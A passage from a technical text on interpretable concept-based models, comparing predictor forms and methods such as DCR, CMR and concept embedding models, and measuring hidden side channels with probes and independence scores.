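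$$w_1 \cdot \text{bed} + w_2 \cdot \text{sofa} + b > 0.$$

To get the two "yes" cases right, a linear layer needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. To get the two "no" cases right, it needs $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, and adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. The two resulting inequalities contradict each other, so a linear layer gets at most three of the four cases right. With weights of 1 and $b = -0.5$, for example, it answers yes whenever at least one of the two is present, and is wrong only when both are.

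A linear layer fails here because of the same property that makes it easy to read. Raising the "bed" score by 0.1 always changes the class score by the same amount and in the same direction, whatever else is in the room. But a bed should count towards a room being single-purpose if there is no sofa, and against it if there is one. If the encoder and predictor are trained jointly, a predictor that is too simple for the task can also push the encoder to distort the concept scores to compensate.

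An *additive model* replaces each weight with a curve, so the class score is $b + h_1(\text{bed}) + h_2(\text{sofa}) + \dots$. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives this as an example of a mostly decomposable model. A reader might see from the curve for "bright" that brightness raises the class score until the "bright" score reaches 0.7 and makes no difference beyond that. Each curve still ignores the other concepts, so an additive model fails the test case for the same reason as a linear layer. A term that depends on both concepts fixes this. The expression $\text{bed} + \text{sofa} - 2 \cdot \text{bed} \cdot \text{sofa}$ is 1 in the two "yes" cases and 0 in the others, but the reader then has to consider bed and sofa together.

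A *decision tree* gets all four cases right with two levels of questions. The first question is whether there is a bed, and the second, on either branch, is whether there is a sofa. For any one photograph, the concepts on its path fix the answer, and no other concept could have changed it. However, trees can grow quickly. If the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, a tree for ten concepts needs all 1,024 endpoints. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares interpretable models, limits the depth of its trees for this reason and also tests a method that searches for the smallest adequate tree. With soft scores, a tree also has to split at a threshold, so a change from 0.49 to 0.51 can reverse the answer.

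With *logical rules*, the same decision becomes a list: the answer is yes if there is a bed and no sofa, or a sofa and no bed. One rule that holds is enough to confirm a "yes", but to confirm a "no", the reader has to check that every rule fails.

A *multilayer network* can also get all four cases right, and a very small one is quite readable. One hidden unit is enough:

$$\text{bed} + \text{sofa} - 2 \cdot \max(0,\ \text{bed} + \text{sofa} - 1).$$

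The last term is zero unless both are present, in which case it cancels the other two. Barbiero and colleagues use almost the same formula in their 2026 paper. They imagine a student who can reason only about weighted sums and a researcher who can also reason about sums with such a bend. Only the researcher can interpret the "exactly one" model. But if the network had a few dozen hidden units, each feeding into the next layer, neither of them could say what it does with a new combination of concepts without running it.

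A *graph network* is an option when the relations between concepts are known. Each concept is a node, and learned functions pass information along the edges. A concept with no path to the output has no influence on it. If there is a path, the concept may matter, but the reader can't tell how if the learned functions are as opaque as a multilayer network.

### How much accuracy the simpler forms give up

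*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) compares several predictors, all with hard concept scores. In one task, the model must add two handwritten digits, with a concept for each possible digit in each position. In another, it must classify a coloured digit as even or odd. In the face task, it must predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has wavy hair, has black hair and is male, and in the review task, whether a restaurant review is positive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

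| Predictor | Sum of two digits | Even or odd | Faces | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0 | 99.1 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 99.4 | 49.6 | 83.2 |
| Multilayer network | 97.4 | 99.4 | 50.3 | 83.7 |

The tree is within one percentage point of the multilayer network on every task, which supports Rudin's argument. The linear predictor is competitive on two tasks and fails on the other two, although its result on the reviews varied enormously between training runs.

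The zero for the sums comes from the two-concept problem on a larger scale. Debot and colleagues treat each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question and count an answer as correct only if all of them are right. For the question "is the sum 9?", the pairs (0, 9) and (1, 8) should get a yes, while (0, 8) and (1, 9) should get a no. The two "yes" pairs together use the same four weights as the two "no" pairs, so no weights can put both "yes" pairs above the threshold and both "no" pairs below it.

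A linear predictor that compares the sums with each other would not have this problem. If the class score for sum $s$ has a weight of $2sd$ on each digit $d$ and a constant of $-s^2$, the correct sum always scores highest. So whether a linear predictor is good enough can depend on how the designer poses the question, and the 0% does not show that linear predictors can't add.

Debot and colleagues also tested the predictors on the CUB birds, using a measure on which guessing scores 50. The linear predictor scored 50.6, the tree 51.8 and the multilayer network 55.8. These low scores probably reflect the set-up of the test more than the choice of predictor, since Koh and colleagues' linear predictors identified about three-quarters of the birds correctly.

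### Deep Concept Reasoner

Ordinary methods for growing trees do not work together with a deep network, so predictors built from trees or rules need a different training method. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) proposed the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), in which neural networks generate a logical rule that the model then applies to the concept scores. Every step is differentiable, so the whole model can learn by gradient descent, as other neural networks do.

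For each concept, DCR starts with a score between 0 and 1 and a concept embedding, which holds more information about the input than the score does. For each class, it then takes four steps:

1. A small network reads the concept's embedding and outputs its *role*, which is 1 if the rule should require the concept to be present and 0 if the rule should require it to be absent.
2. Another network reads the embeddings and outputs the concept's *relevance*, which is 1 if the rule should include the concept and 0 if it should ignore it.
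3. The model compares the score with the role. If the role is 1, the result is the score $c$. If the role is 0, the result is $1 - c$. For an irrelevant concept, the model sets the result to 1, so that it can't make the rule fail.
4. A fuzzy "and" combines the results. Ordinary "and" works only on true and false, while a fuzzy version works on degrees of truth. DCR takes the smallest result.

In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the class is "banana" and the object is soft, yellow and not round.

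| Concept | Score | Role | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (ignored) |
| round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest result is 1, so the object is a banana, and the rule is "not round and yellow". Suppose the scores were 0.9 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.7 for "yellow", with the same roles and relevance. The results would be 1, 0.8 and 0.7, so the output would be 0.7. A reader could conclude that "yellow" alone set this value, because it had the lowest result of the required conditions. A small change in the score for "round" would not affect the output, whereas in a weighted sum, changing the score of any concept with a nonzero weight would change the total.

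DCR's results were strong at the time. It reached 97.4% accuracy on sums of two handwritten digits, while four systems that already had the rules of addition reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR had to learn the rules without labels for the individual digits. It found, for example, that a sum of 17 means a 9 followed by an 8 or an 8 followed by a 9. On a dataset built from the "exactly one" problem, it recovered all four correct rules. Barbiero and colleagues report error rates of at most 0.02% for these rules. Roles and relevance can take values between 0 and 1, so the researchers round them to get a readable rule, and the error rate measures only how often the rounded rule disagrees with the original fuzzy rule.

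DCR did less well in Debot and colleagues' later comparison. It reached 90.7% on the sums, 67.3% on the reviews and 35.7% on the faces, where even the linear predictor reached 49.0%.

### A readable rule from an unreadable source

Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's decision as "totally interpretable". This is partly true for a single output, since anyone can check that the displayed rule and scores lead to the answer. But two neural networks generate a new rule for each input.

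These networks can determine the answer by themselves. Suppose the score for "bed" is 1. The rule is "bed", which is true, if the role network outputs 1, and "not bed", which is false, if it outputs 0. The same photograph with the same scores can therefore get either answer, each with a short, valid rule. A reader who saw "bedroom, because there is a bed" would not know that the model might use the opposite rule for a similar photograph.

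One of Barbiero and colleagues' tests suggests that this happens to some extent. Each example consists of two arrows, and two concepts record whether each arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow. The model must decide whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other, which the concept scores alone do not determine. Yet DCR's largest advantage over predictors that use only the scores, up to about 25%, was on tasks of this type. Barbiero and colleagues explain that the embeddings hold more information than the scores. That extra information can affect the answer only through the choice of rule, and the displayed rule does not include it.

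The reader therefore can't predict what DCR will do with a new input, even knowing all the concept scores, so DCR doesn't have inference equivariance with respect to its concepts. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the model's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable, and suggest collecting the rules from all training examples and joining them with "or". This usefully summarises past rules, but the networks may generate a different rule for the next input. A decision tree or a linear layer doesn't need such a summary, because it applies the same computation to every input.

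### A fixed set of rules

Debot and colleagues designed the Concept-Based Memory Reasoner (CMR) to address this. During training, CMR learns a limited number of rules, called the rulebook, which is fixed afterwards. As in DCR, each concept in a rule must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For a new input, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to each rule, and the model applies the rules to the concept scores. The output is the average of the rules' results, weighted by these probabilities, though it is easier to think of the selector as picking one rule.

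A person can read the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model. One rule that CMR learned from restaurant reviews classifies a review as negative if it does not describe the food, the ambience or the noise level as good. For coloured digits, CMR learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even.

It is also possible to prove statements about the model that hold whichever rule the selector picks. Suppose the rulebook for a class has two rules, "$c_1$" and "$c_1$ and not $c_2$". Then:

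- If $c_1$ is absent, both rules fail and the answer must be no.
- If $c_1$ is present and $c_2$ is absent, both rules hold and the answer must be yes.
- If both concepts are present, the first rule gives yes and the second gives no, so the answer depends on the selector.

A program can check such statements for larger rulebooks. Debot and colleagues used one to confirm that their face model never predicts wavy hair for someone it scores as bald.

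Experts can edit the rulebook too. In one experiment, the researchers made the rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules for adding digits, and CMR learned some wrong ones. When they added correct rules by hand halfway through training, the model in every run started to use them and corrected the rules it had learned before.

The selector remains opaque. It reads the input rather than the concept scores, and Debot and colleagues prove that with the wrong rulebook it can determine the answer by itself, in which case it "simply becomes a proxy" for that answer. Three rules are enough: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. The selector can then answer yes by picking the rule that is always true, and no by picking whichever of the other two fails for the given scores.

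To prevent this, they add a term to the training objective that rewards rules for resembling the concepts of the inputs they apply to. A rule that uses none of the concepts, or requires all of them, resembles few real inputs. The term applies only to examples where the correct answer is yes. When the answer is no, the selected rule only has to evaluate to false, so it may have little to do with the input. CMR's explanations of why something is *not* a member of a class therefore deserve less trust.

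The selector still has considerable influence. Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task. A predictor that sees only the remaining concepts can't tell a 0 from a 1, so even if it reads all the other digits perfectly and guesses as well as possible, it will get only about 82% of the sums right. The decision tree reached 77.6%, but CMR reached 94.7% and DCR 92.2%. Both must have got the missing information from another source, and for CMR that can only be the selector. On the faces, CMR reached 63.2%, close to the 65.3% of an ordinary network and well above the roughly 50% of predictors that use only the scores.

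Unlike DCR, CMR lets a person discover the extent of the problem before using the model. If the rulebook contains a rule that is always true, anyone who reads it can see that the selector can force a yes. If all rules require $c_1$, the selector can't produce a yes without it. Barbiero and colleagues (2025) similarly write that the possible rules are finite and verifiable, but the choice among them depends on the input. A display for CMR should therefore show both the rule the selector picked and the rules it didn't, and indicate whether the others would have given the same answer.

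### Attributing a network's output to its concepts

A designer who keeps a multilayer network as predictor can still estimate how much each concept contributed. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. The method starts with all concepts at their reference values and switches them to their actual scores one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. The effect of a concept may depend on which others have already been switched, so the method averages over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when the concepts in the set $S$ have their actual scores and the rest have their reference values, then concept $j$ out of $k$ gets

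$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(k - |S| - 1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

These values add up exactly to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference. For a linear predictor, each value is the weight times the difference between the score and the reference, so the method agrees with the simpler calculation.

For other predictors, the values still add up to the exact total, but they do not determine how the concepts combine. Take a room with a bed and a sofa in the "exactly one" case, with absence as the reference. The correct output is 0. Adding "bed" first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. These changes average to zero, and the same is true of "sofa", so both concepts appear not to matter even though removing either one would change the output. An empty room has the same two values and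 the same output, but there the values are zero because both concepts are absent.

Like weighted contributions, the values also depend on the reference. If the reference is instead an average over all four combinations, each concept gets −0.25 in the room with both. The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added concept. Ten concepts have 1,024 sets, but for the 112 bird concepts a program can sample only a tiny fraction of the sets, so the values become estimates.

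Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models applies here. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same as the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions". A summary can rely on different inputs from the model. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica journalists who fitted a linear model, with race as an input, to the outputs of the recidivism prediction tool COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such tools use, the fitted model could match COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS depended on race only through those two factors.

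Barbiero and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that if a person understands a network through a simpler stand-in, someone has to check both that the person can predict the stand-in and that the stand-in matches the network. With a few hard concepts, a designer can do the second check completely. For ten concepts, the designer can run the network on all 1,024 combinations, fit a short decision tree to the results and count the disagreements. If there are none, the tree can replace the network. Otherwise, the designer at least knows for which combinations the explanation is wrong. With soft scores or many concepts, the designer can check only a sample.

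### Language models as predictors

A language model can take a list of concepts and return a class with a paragraph of reasons, as in *Chat-CBM* (2025). An ordinary concept bottleneck model first narrows the choice to a few candidate classes. The language model then receives a prompt containing the concepts found in the new image, randomly chosen examples of each candidate class with their concepts, background knowledge about the classes, and an instruction to give an analysis and an answer.

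The analysis may be easier to read than any weighted sum, but it is part of the model's output. The computation that produced it uses billions of weights, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons determined the answer. Lipton described the same problem in an earlier system, in which one model chose actions and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. Such explanations may be plausible without being faithful to the decision. Lipton compared them with human explanations, citing reports that college admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

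In *Chat-CBM*, the analysis comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. But the answer can also depend on the examples in the prompt, the order of the candidates, or what the language model learned about the classes in training. For example, a model trained on text that describes crows as black may answer "crow" for reasons that don't appear in the concept scores.

A language model might well solve the "exactly one" case, and trying all four combinations would show whether it does, although this does not test the model's stated reasons. With more concepts, there are too many combinations to try them all, but the designer can test the stated reasons on a sample of inputs. If the stated reason for answering "living room" is "there is no bed", changing the "bed" score to 1 should change the answer, or at least make it less certain. Changing a concept described as irrelevant should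 leave the answer as it was. If the answers fail these tests, the stated reasons are not a reliable account of the decision. If they pass, the designer has evidence about the tested inputs, but still no computation that a person could follow.

A designer can draw on a language model's knowledge without using the model as the predictor by asking for its reasoning once and reusing it for every input. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) has a language model lay out a single graph of concepts for the whole task. A separate small predictor learns each concept in the graph, so developers can trace a wrong answer to the concept that caused it and retrain that part. How much of the reasoning a reader can follow depends on the form of the small predictors, and a designer can choose a tree or a short rule for each.

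## Checking that the output depends only on the concepts shown

DCR and CMR both display a readable rule, but the neural network that chooses the rule has access to more than the concept scores. Other concept-based models have the same weakness in less obvious places. For example, the predictor may be a plain weighted sum that includes numbers the explanation doesn't show. Users usually can't detect these extra inputs by reading the explanation, because the displayed scores can look the same with or without them.

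### Routes around the displayed scores

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, cover these models with one formula. Next to the concept scores $\hat{c}$, the model computes a *side channel* $z(x)$, meaning any further information about the input, and the predictor receives both:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c},\, z(x)).$$

The simplest side channel is a set of extra unnamed units in the layer that holds the concept scores. These units have no labels, so training can fill them with whatever helps predict the output. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested a model with 112 named units and 1,680 unnamed ones on the CUB bird dataset.

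A *residual connection* runs directly from the input to the class scores and adds one number to each:

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\,\hat{c}_j + z_y(x).$$

In the room example, the four concepts put living room ahead of bedroom by 1.08. A residual connection that added 1.5 to the bedroom score would change the answer to "bedroom" without changing any concept's score, weight or contribution. A careful user might notice that the contributions still favour living room. But if the residual added to the living room score instead, nothing would look wrong, even if it was much larger than all the contributions together.

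Other models represent each concept with a vector as well as a score, and pass the vector to the predictor. DCR and CMR also fit the formula, and their side channel is the choice of rule.

Designers add these routes because a concept set rarely includes everything relevant to the output, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with missing concepts may need them. But the routes undermine the claim that the displayed concepts explain the output, even if the predictor is easy to follow. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear layer that receives the concept scores and one unnamed unit. If that unit already encodes the answer, the layer can put all its weight on that unit. The calculation is then easy to follow but doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

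The first step is to check in the code whether the predictor receives more numbers than the explanation displays. If it does, the output can depend on information that the explanation doesn't show, and the next step is to measure how much the model relies on that information.

### The Concept Embedding Model, step by step

The Concept Embedding Model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in the 2022 paper, is a good example because its final step is linear and it displays a score for every concept. It processes a photograph in five steps:

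1. A pretrained network turns the photograph into a vector $h$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small one-layer networks turn $h$ into two vectors of $m$ numbers each. One, $\hat{c}_i^+$, stands for the concept being present, and the other, $\hat{c}_i^-$, for its being absent.
3. A scoring function, the same for all concepts, reads both vectors and outputs a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. This is the score that the user sees.
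4. The model mixes the two vectors according to the score: $\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-$.
5. It joins the mixed vectors of all $k$ concepts end to end and passes the resulting $k \times m$ numbers to a linear layer, which computes the class scores.

During joint training, the researchers replace each score with its true value with 25% probability, so that the model learns to respond to corrections. To correct a score in use, a person sets it to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixture with $\hat{c}_i^+$ or $\hat{c}_i^-$ alone, respectively.

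To classify birds, the researchers used a vector of 16 numbers for each of the 112 concepts. The linear layer therefore receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers, while the user sees only 112 scores. With 200 species, the layer has 358,400 weights.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this linear layer interpretable. But a weight is only informative if the number it multiplies means something, and nobody knows what the seventh number in the vector for "white wings" stands for. A designer could try to avoid the problem by adding up the 16 terms that belong to each concept. If $w_{yi}$ is the list of 16 weights that connect concept $i$ to class $y$, the concept's total contribution is

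$$w_{yi} \cdot \hat{c}_i = w_{yi} \cdot \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i \; w_{yi} \cdot (\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-).$$

This has the form of a constant plus a weight times the score, but both the constant and the weight depend on $\hat{c}_i^+$ and $\hat{c}_i^-$, which the model computes anew from each photograph. In an ordinary linear predictor, the constant and the weight are the same for every photograph.

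The same score can therefore count for a class in one photograph and against it in another. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and two photographs both scored 1 for "bed". $\hat{c}^+$ is (2, 1) in the first photograph and (1, 2) in the second. With bedroom weights of 1 and −1, "bed" contributes +1 to bedroom in the first photograph and −1 in the second. If all other scores were equal, the two explanations would show identical concepts, but the model could still give different answers. Correcting the scores does not help, because $\hat{c}^+$ still comes from the photograph. A person could give two birds the same values for all 112 scores, and the model could still predict different species.

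### What the vectors hold besides the concept

Several of the 2022 results indicate that the vectors carry a lot of extra information. In a plot of the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two separate groups, and within each group, birds of the same species lay close together. The vector therefore carries information about a bird's species beyond the colour of its wings.

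The two-arrow task from the tests of DCR gives a clearer measure. The arrows point in random directions, so someone who knows both concepts perfectly can be right only 75% of the time. The Concept Embedding Model was right 97.1% of the time, so its predictor must have received information that the two concepts do not contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues retrained their model on CUB with fewer concepts. It identified 77.1% of the birds with all 112 concepts and 76.8% with a random 28 of them. Models that passed only the scores to the predictor lost more accuracy as the number of concepts fell. They count this robustness as an advantage because concept labels are expensive. But if three-quarters of the displayed concepts can be removed with little change in accuracy, an explanation based on those concepts may leave out much of what the model uses.

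A linear classifier fitted to the vectors of the 28-concept model could also predict the 84 concepts that the researchers had withheld, getting 94.3% of the labels right. Always answering "absent" would do fairly well too, because the 112 concepts form 28 groups of mutually exclusive options, so at least three-quarters of them are absent from any bird. Still, a model with unnamed units instead of concept embeddings reached only 91.8% in the same test.

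Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, found a way to extract some of this information. A model that has learned only the concept "contains vegetables" may represent onions and carrots differently in that concept's vector. The researchers collect the vectors for one concept from the training images, separate those with a score above 0.5 from the rest, and fit a sparse autoencoder to each group. This network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features from a long list. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, which a person can try to name by looking at the training images that activate it most strongly.

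An explanation such as "contains vegetables: 0.95" may conceal that the predictor responded to carrots. Hill and colleagues build the sub-concepts they discover into a new model, which can display them and let users correct them. This makes the explanation more detailed, but the output can still depend on more than the concepts shown, because the new model also passes mixed vectors to its linear layer.

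### Fitting a fresh classifier to the displayed scores

A simple test can show how much of a model's accuracy the displayed scores could account for. It requires only the model, some data with known outputs, and standard software:

1. Freeze the model. Run it on the training and test inputs, and save the scores exactly as the user would see them.
2. Fit a new linear classifier that predicts the correct output from the saved training scores alone. Let the fitting run until it converges.
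3. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the test inputs and subtract it from the model's own accuracy. The difference is the *bypass gap*.
4. Round the scores to 0 or 1 and fit another classifier. The accuracy lost by rounding is the *encoding gap*.
5. If the model has concept embeddings, fit a classifier of the same kind to them. Its advantage over the classifier in step 2 is the *embedding gap*.

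Researchers call such a classifier a probe. If an interface shows only the five highest scores, step 1 should save those five and set the rest to zero, since the user can't see the others.

Saralajew and colleagues applied this procedure to the Concept Embedding Model and to a plain, jointly trained bottleneck model on CUB. They trained each model three times with image-level labels and three times with the usual class-level labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

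| Labels and model | Own accuracy | Probe on displayed scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level, embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Image-level, plain bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Class-level, embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
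| Class-level, plain bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

With image-level labels, the embedding model is nine percentage points more accurate than the plain model. But the accuracy its displayed scores support is five points lower than for the plain model. Its whole advantage therefore comes from information that the user doesn't see. Comparing the two models by accuracy alone would favour the embedding model, even though its explanations account for less.

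The bypass gap is smaller with class-level labels, probably because those labels give every photograph of a species the same list of concepts. Scores that reproduce the list already identify most species, which leaves less for the embeddings to add. A test on class-level labels can therefore understate how much a bypass would matter on data where concepts vary within a class.

A poorly fitted probe would produce a gap even without a bypass, but poor fitting is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points. When applied to the embeddings, the same kind of probe recovered the embedding model's full accuracy with image-level labels and came within two points of it with class-level labels.

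Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the plain model's bypass gap directly with the embedding model's. The plain model's predictor was trained together with its encoder, while the probe used frozen scores, and this difference alone might explain part of the gap. They had no embedding probe for the plain model that could separate this effect from a bypass. In the strict design, a plain bottleneck has no second route, so its gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points roughly indicate how large a gap can be without a bypass. The 1.0-point gap is also smaller than the standard deviation of the model's own accuracy across training runs, which was 2.7 points.

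All of these figures come from one dataset with noisy labels, and Saralajew and colleagues do not offer them as estimates for other data.

Some of the bypass gap may come from combinations of the displayed concepts that a linear probe cannot compute from the scores, rather than from outside information. In the "exactly one of two concepts" task, the two scores determine the answer, but no linear classifier can compute it from them. An embedding can store "bed and no sofa" as a separate number, which a linear probe can use. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can help distinguish these combinations from outside information. The audit provides limited evidence about the size of this effect on CUB. When Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species directly from the workers' labels, leaving out the least certain ones, a small neural network reached 37.5% and a linear classifier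 32.5%. If flexibility helped about as much with the model's scores, it would explain a third of the 15-point gap.

A model and a probe that each identify about 60% of the birds correctly could be right about different birds, so it also helps to count how often they agree. The audit includes a version of this test for the embedding model trained on class-level labels. The researchers rounded each photograph's concept scores, found the species with the most similar list of concepts, and compared it with the model's answer. The model named the best-matching species for 79.5% of the photographs and a different species for the rest.

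A small bypass gap also doesn't show what information the scores contain. With image-level labels, the plain model's scores give 57.2% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the workers' own labels. Either the scores capture fine differences in colour and shape that yes-or-no labels miss, or they carry information unrelated to the named concepts.

### Switching the side channel off

A probe measures what someone *could* predict from the displayed scores, not whether the model uses them. Suppose a side channel contains a scrambled copy of the concept scores, and the predictor uses only the copy. The probe would show no gap, because the displayed scores hold the same information, yet changing a displayed score would not affect the output. Debot and Marra raise the same objection to an older measure, the concept completeness score, which estimates how much of the relevant information the concepts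 hold.

Their own measure tests the model directly. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training data. In the second run, only the concept scores can make one input's output differ from another's. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer:

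$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = \bar{y}_i\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the usual answer, $\bar{y}_i$ is the answer with the side channel fixed, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. A score of 60% means that for four inputs in ten, the answer depended on information outside the displayed concepts. With 1,000 test inputs, the result is accurate to within about four percentage points at 95% confidence.

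Debot and Marra measured five kinds of model, including the Concept Embedding Model, DCR and CMR. The concepts were sufficient for one task, adding two handwritten digits, but not for the others, predicting from photographs of celebrities whether they were male, young or attractive. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those with flexible predictors on the digit sums, where the side channel was unnecessary. Training for accuracy doesn't favor the concepts over an equally useful side channel, so a designer can't assume that a model will use the side channel only for information the concepts lack.

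The remedy they propose is to add the difference between the two runs to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error in outputs and concepts} + \beta \cdot D(\hat{y}, \bar{y}).$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and a larger $\beta$ makes the model rely less on the side channel. On the digit sums, flexible predictors then stopped using the side channel and remained accurate. On the faces, the designer had to choose how much accuracy to give up. The loss in accuracy can be small. In one comparison, a linear predictor with unnamed units was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units, whereas with it the largest weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair".

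Linear predictors did badly on the digit sums in a different way. They were either accurate but almost completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but inaccurate. The concepts were sufficient, but a linear layer couldn't combine them as required, so the side channel had to supply the combinations. CMR had similar trouble, although its rules should have been able to express the task. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and independent of the side channel.

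If fixing the side channel makes a model much less accurate, a designer should try a tree or another nonlinear predictor on the same concept scores before looking for new concepts. If that restores the accuracy, the concepts were sufficient and the predictor was too simple. If it doesn't, the concepts, or the encoder's scores for them, probably lack something the task requires.

One of two simpler but less reliable tests is to correct the concept scores and see whether the outputs improve. In the 2022 tests, corrections hardly improved the outputs of the model with unnamed units, which suggests that its predictor depended little on the scores. But even if corrections improve the outputs, there may still be a bypass, since a predictor can depend on both the scores and the side channel. The Concept Embedding Model responds well to corrections but still has a bypass gap of 15 points on image-level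 labels.

The other test checks whether the side channel holds any information about the named concepts. Debot and Marra show that the absence of such information is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output to depend only on those concepts. It is not sufficient because the side channel can still determine the output through the other information it contains. It is not necessary because the predictor may ignore a side channel that is full of concept information.

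The independence score may exaggerate the dependence, because the average of many embeddings may be a vector unlike any the predictor received in training, and the predictor may respond to it erratically. Debot and Marra partly avoid this problem in the models they train with the penalty, because those models learn a suitable fixed value. For a finished model, it makes sense to try several fixed values and to report the probe's result as well.

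### Language models with a concept layer

The same problem is harder to avoid in a language model, which has to choose each word from tens of thousands of candidates. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) presents one kind of model for classifying text and another for writing it. The classifier is an ordinary bottleneck that scores a text on named concepts and computes the class from those scores with a linear layer. The writing model can't work this way because a few concepts such as topic or sentiment don't determine the next word, so its final step uses both the concept layer and a second layer without named concepts.

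To keep the two apart, the researchers train a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, and train the language model to make that classifier fail. For example, this encourages the model to express sentiment through the unit labelled "sentiment", which makes the model easier to steer. But this training doesn't limit how much the unnamed layer contributes to the choice of words. The concept scores may therefore explain why a review is negative, but they can't explain other details, such as why it mentions the soup.

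The company Guide Labs uses many more concepts. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and described it as the first that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the company's models score each candidate token by summing contributions from named concepts, contributions from unnamed ones, and a remainder. Guide Labs trained models of this type across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power and reports that capability and interpretability improved with scale.

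The documentation for Guide Labs' software describes a term called epsilon, which appears to be this remainder, as a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity". "Small" is not a measurement, and the unnamed concepts matter as well. A unit that training has discovered but nobody has named is part of the side channel as far as the reader is concerned. An invented example with two candidates for the next word shows what is at stake:

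| Part of the score | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 6.0 | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Total | 9.6 | 9.1 | +0.5 |

Named and unnamed concepts together supply 94% of the score for "Paris", and the remainder supplies 6%. Without the remainder, though, "Lyon" would score higher than "Paris", 9.2 to 9.0. The concepts explain why both candidates are French cities, but the remainder determines which one scores higher. The named concepts alone supply only 62.5% of the score for "Paris", so reporting the combined 94% would also overstate how much of the score the reader can understand.

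A large remainder can also be harmless. If it added 5 to every token's score, it could make up a large share of each total without changing any probability. Differences in the remainder between tokens matter more than its size. If the chosen token's remainder exceeds each rival's by less than its lead in total score over that rival, deleting the remainder can't change which token comes first.

A small remainder is also only weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. If a model has as many independent concept vectors as its internal state has numbers, a weighted sum of those vectors can reproduce any state exactly, so the remainder could be zero whatever the concepts were called.

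The model appears to learn from a penalty that aligns its internal features with labelled concepts. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, warns that this could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect" on its decisions. If the token scores really are sums of concept contributions, removing a contribution must change the score, so the concepts do have an effect in that narrow sense. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* gives examples in which changing concepts removed unwanted content from the output. But a unit can affect the output without representing the concept it is labelled with, and the unnamed parts may still determine the choice.

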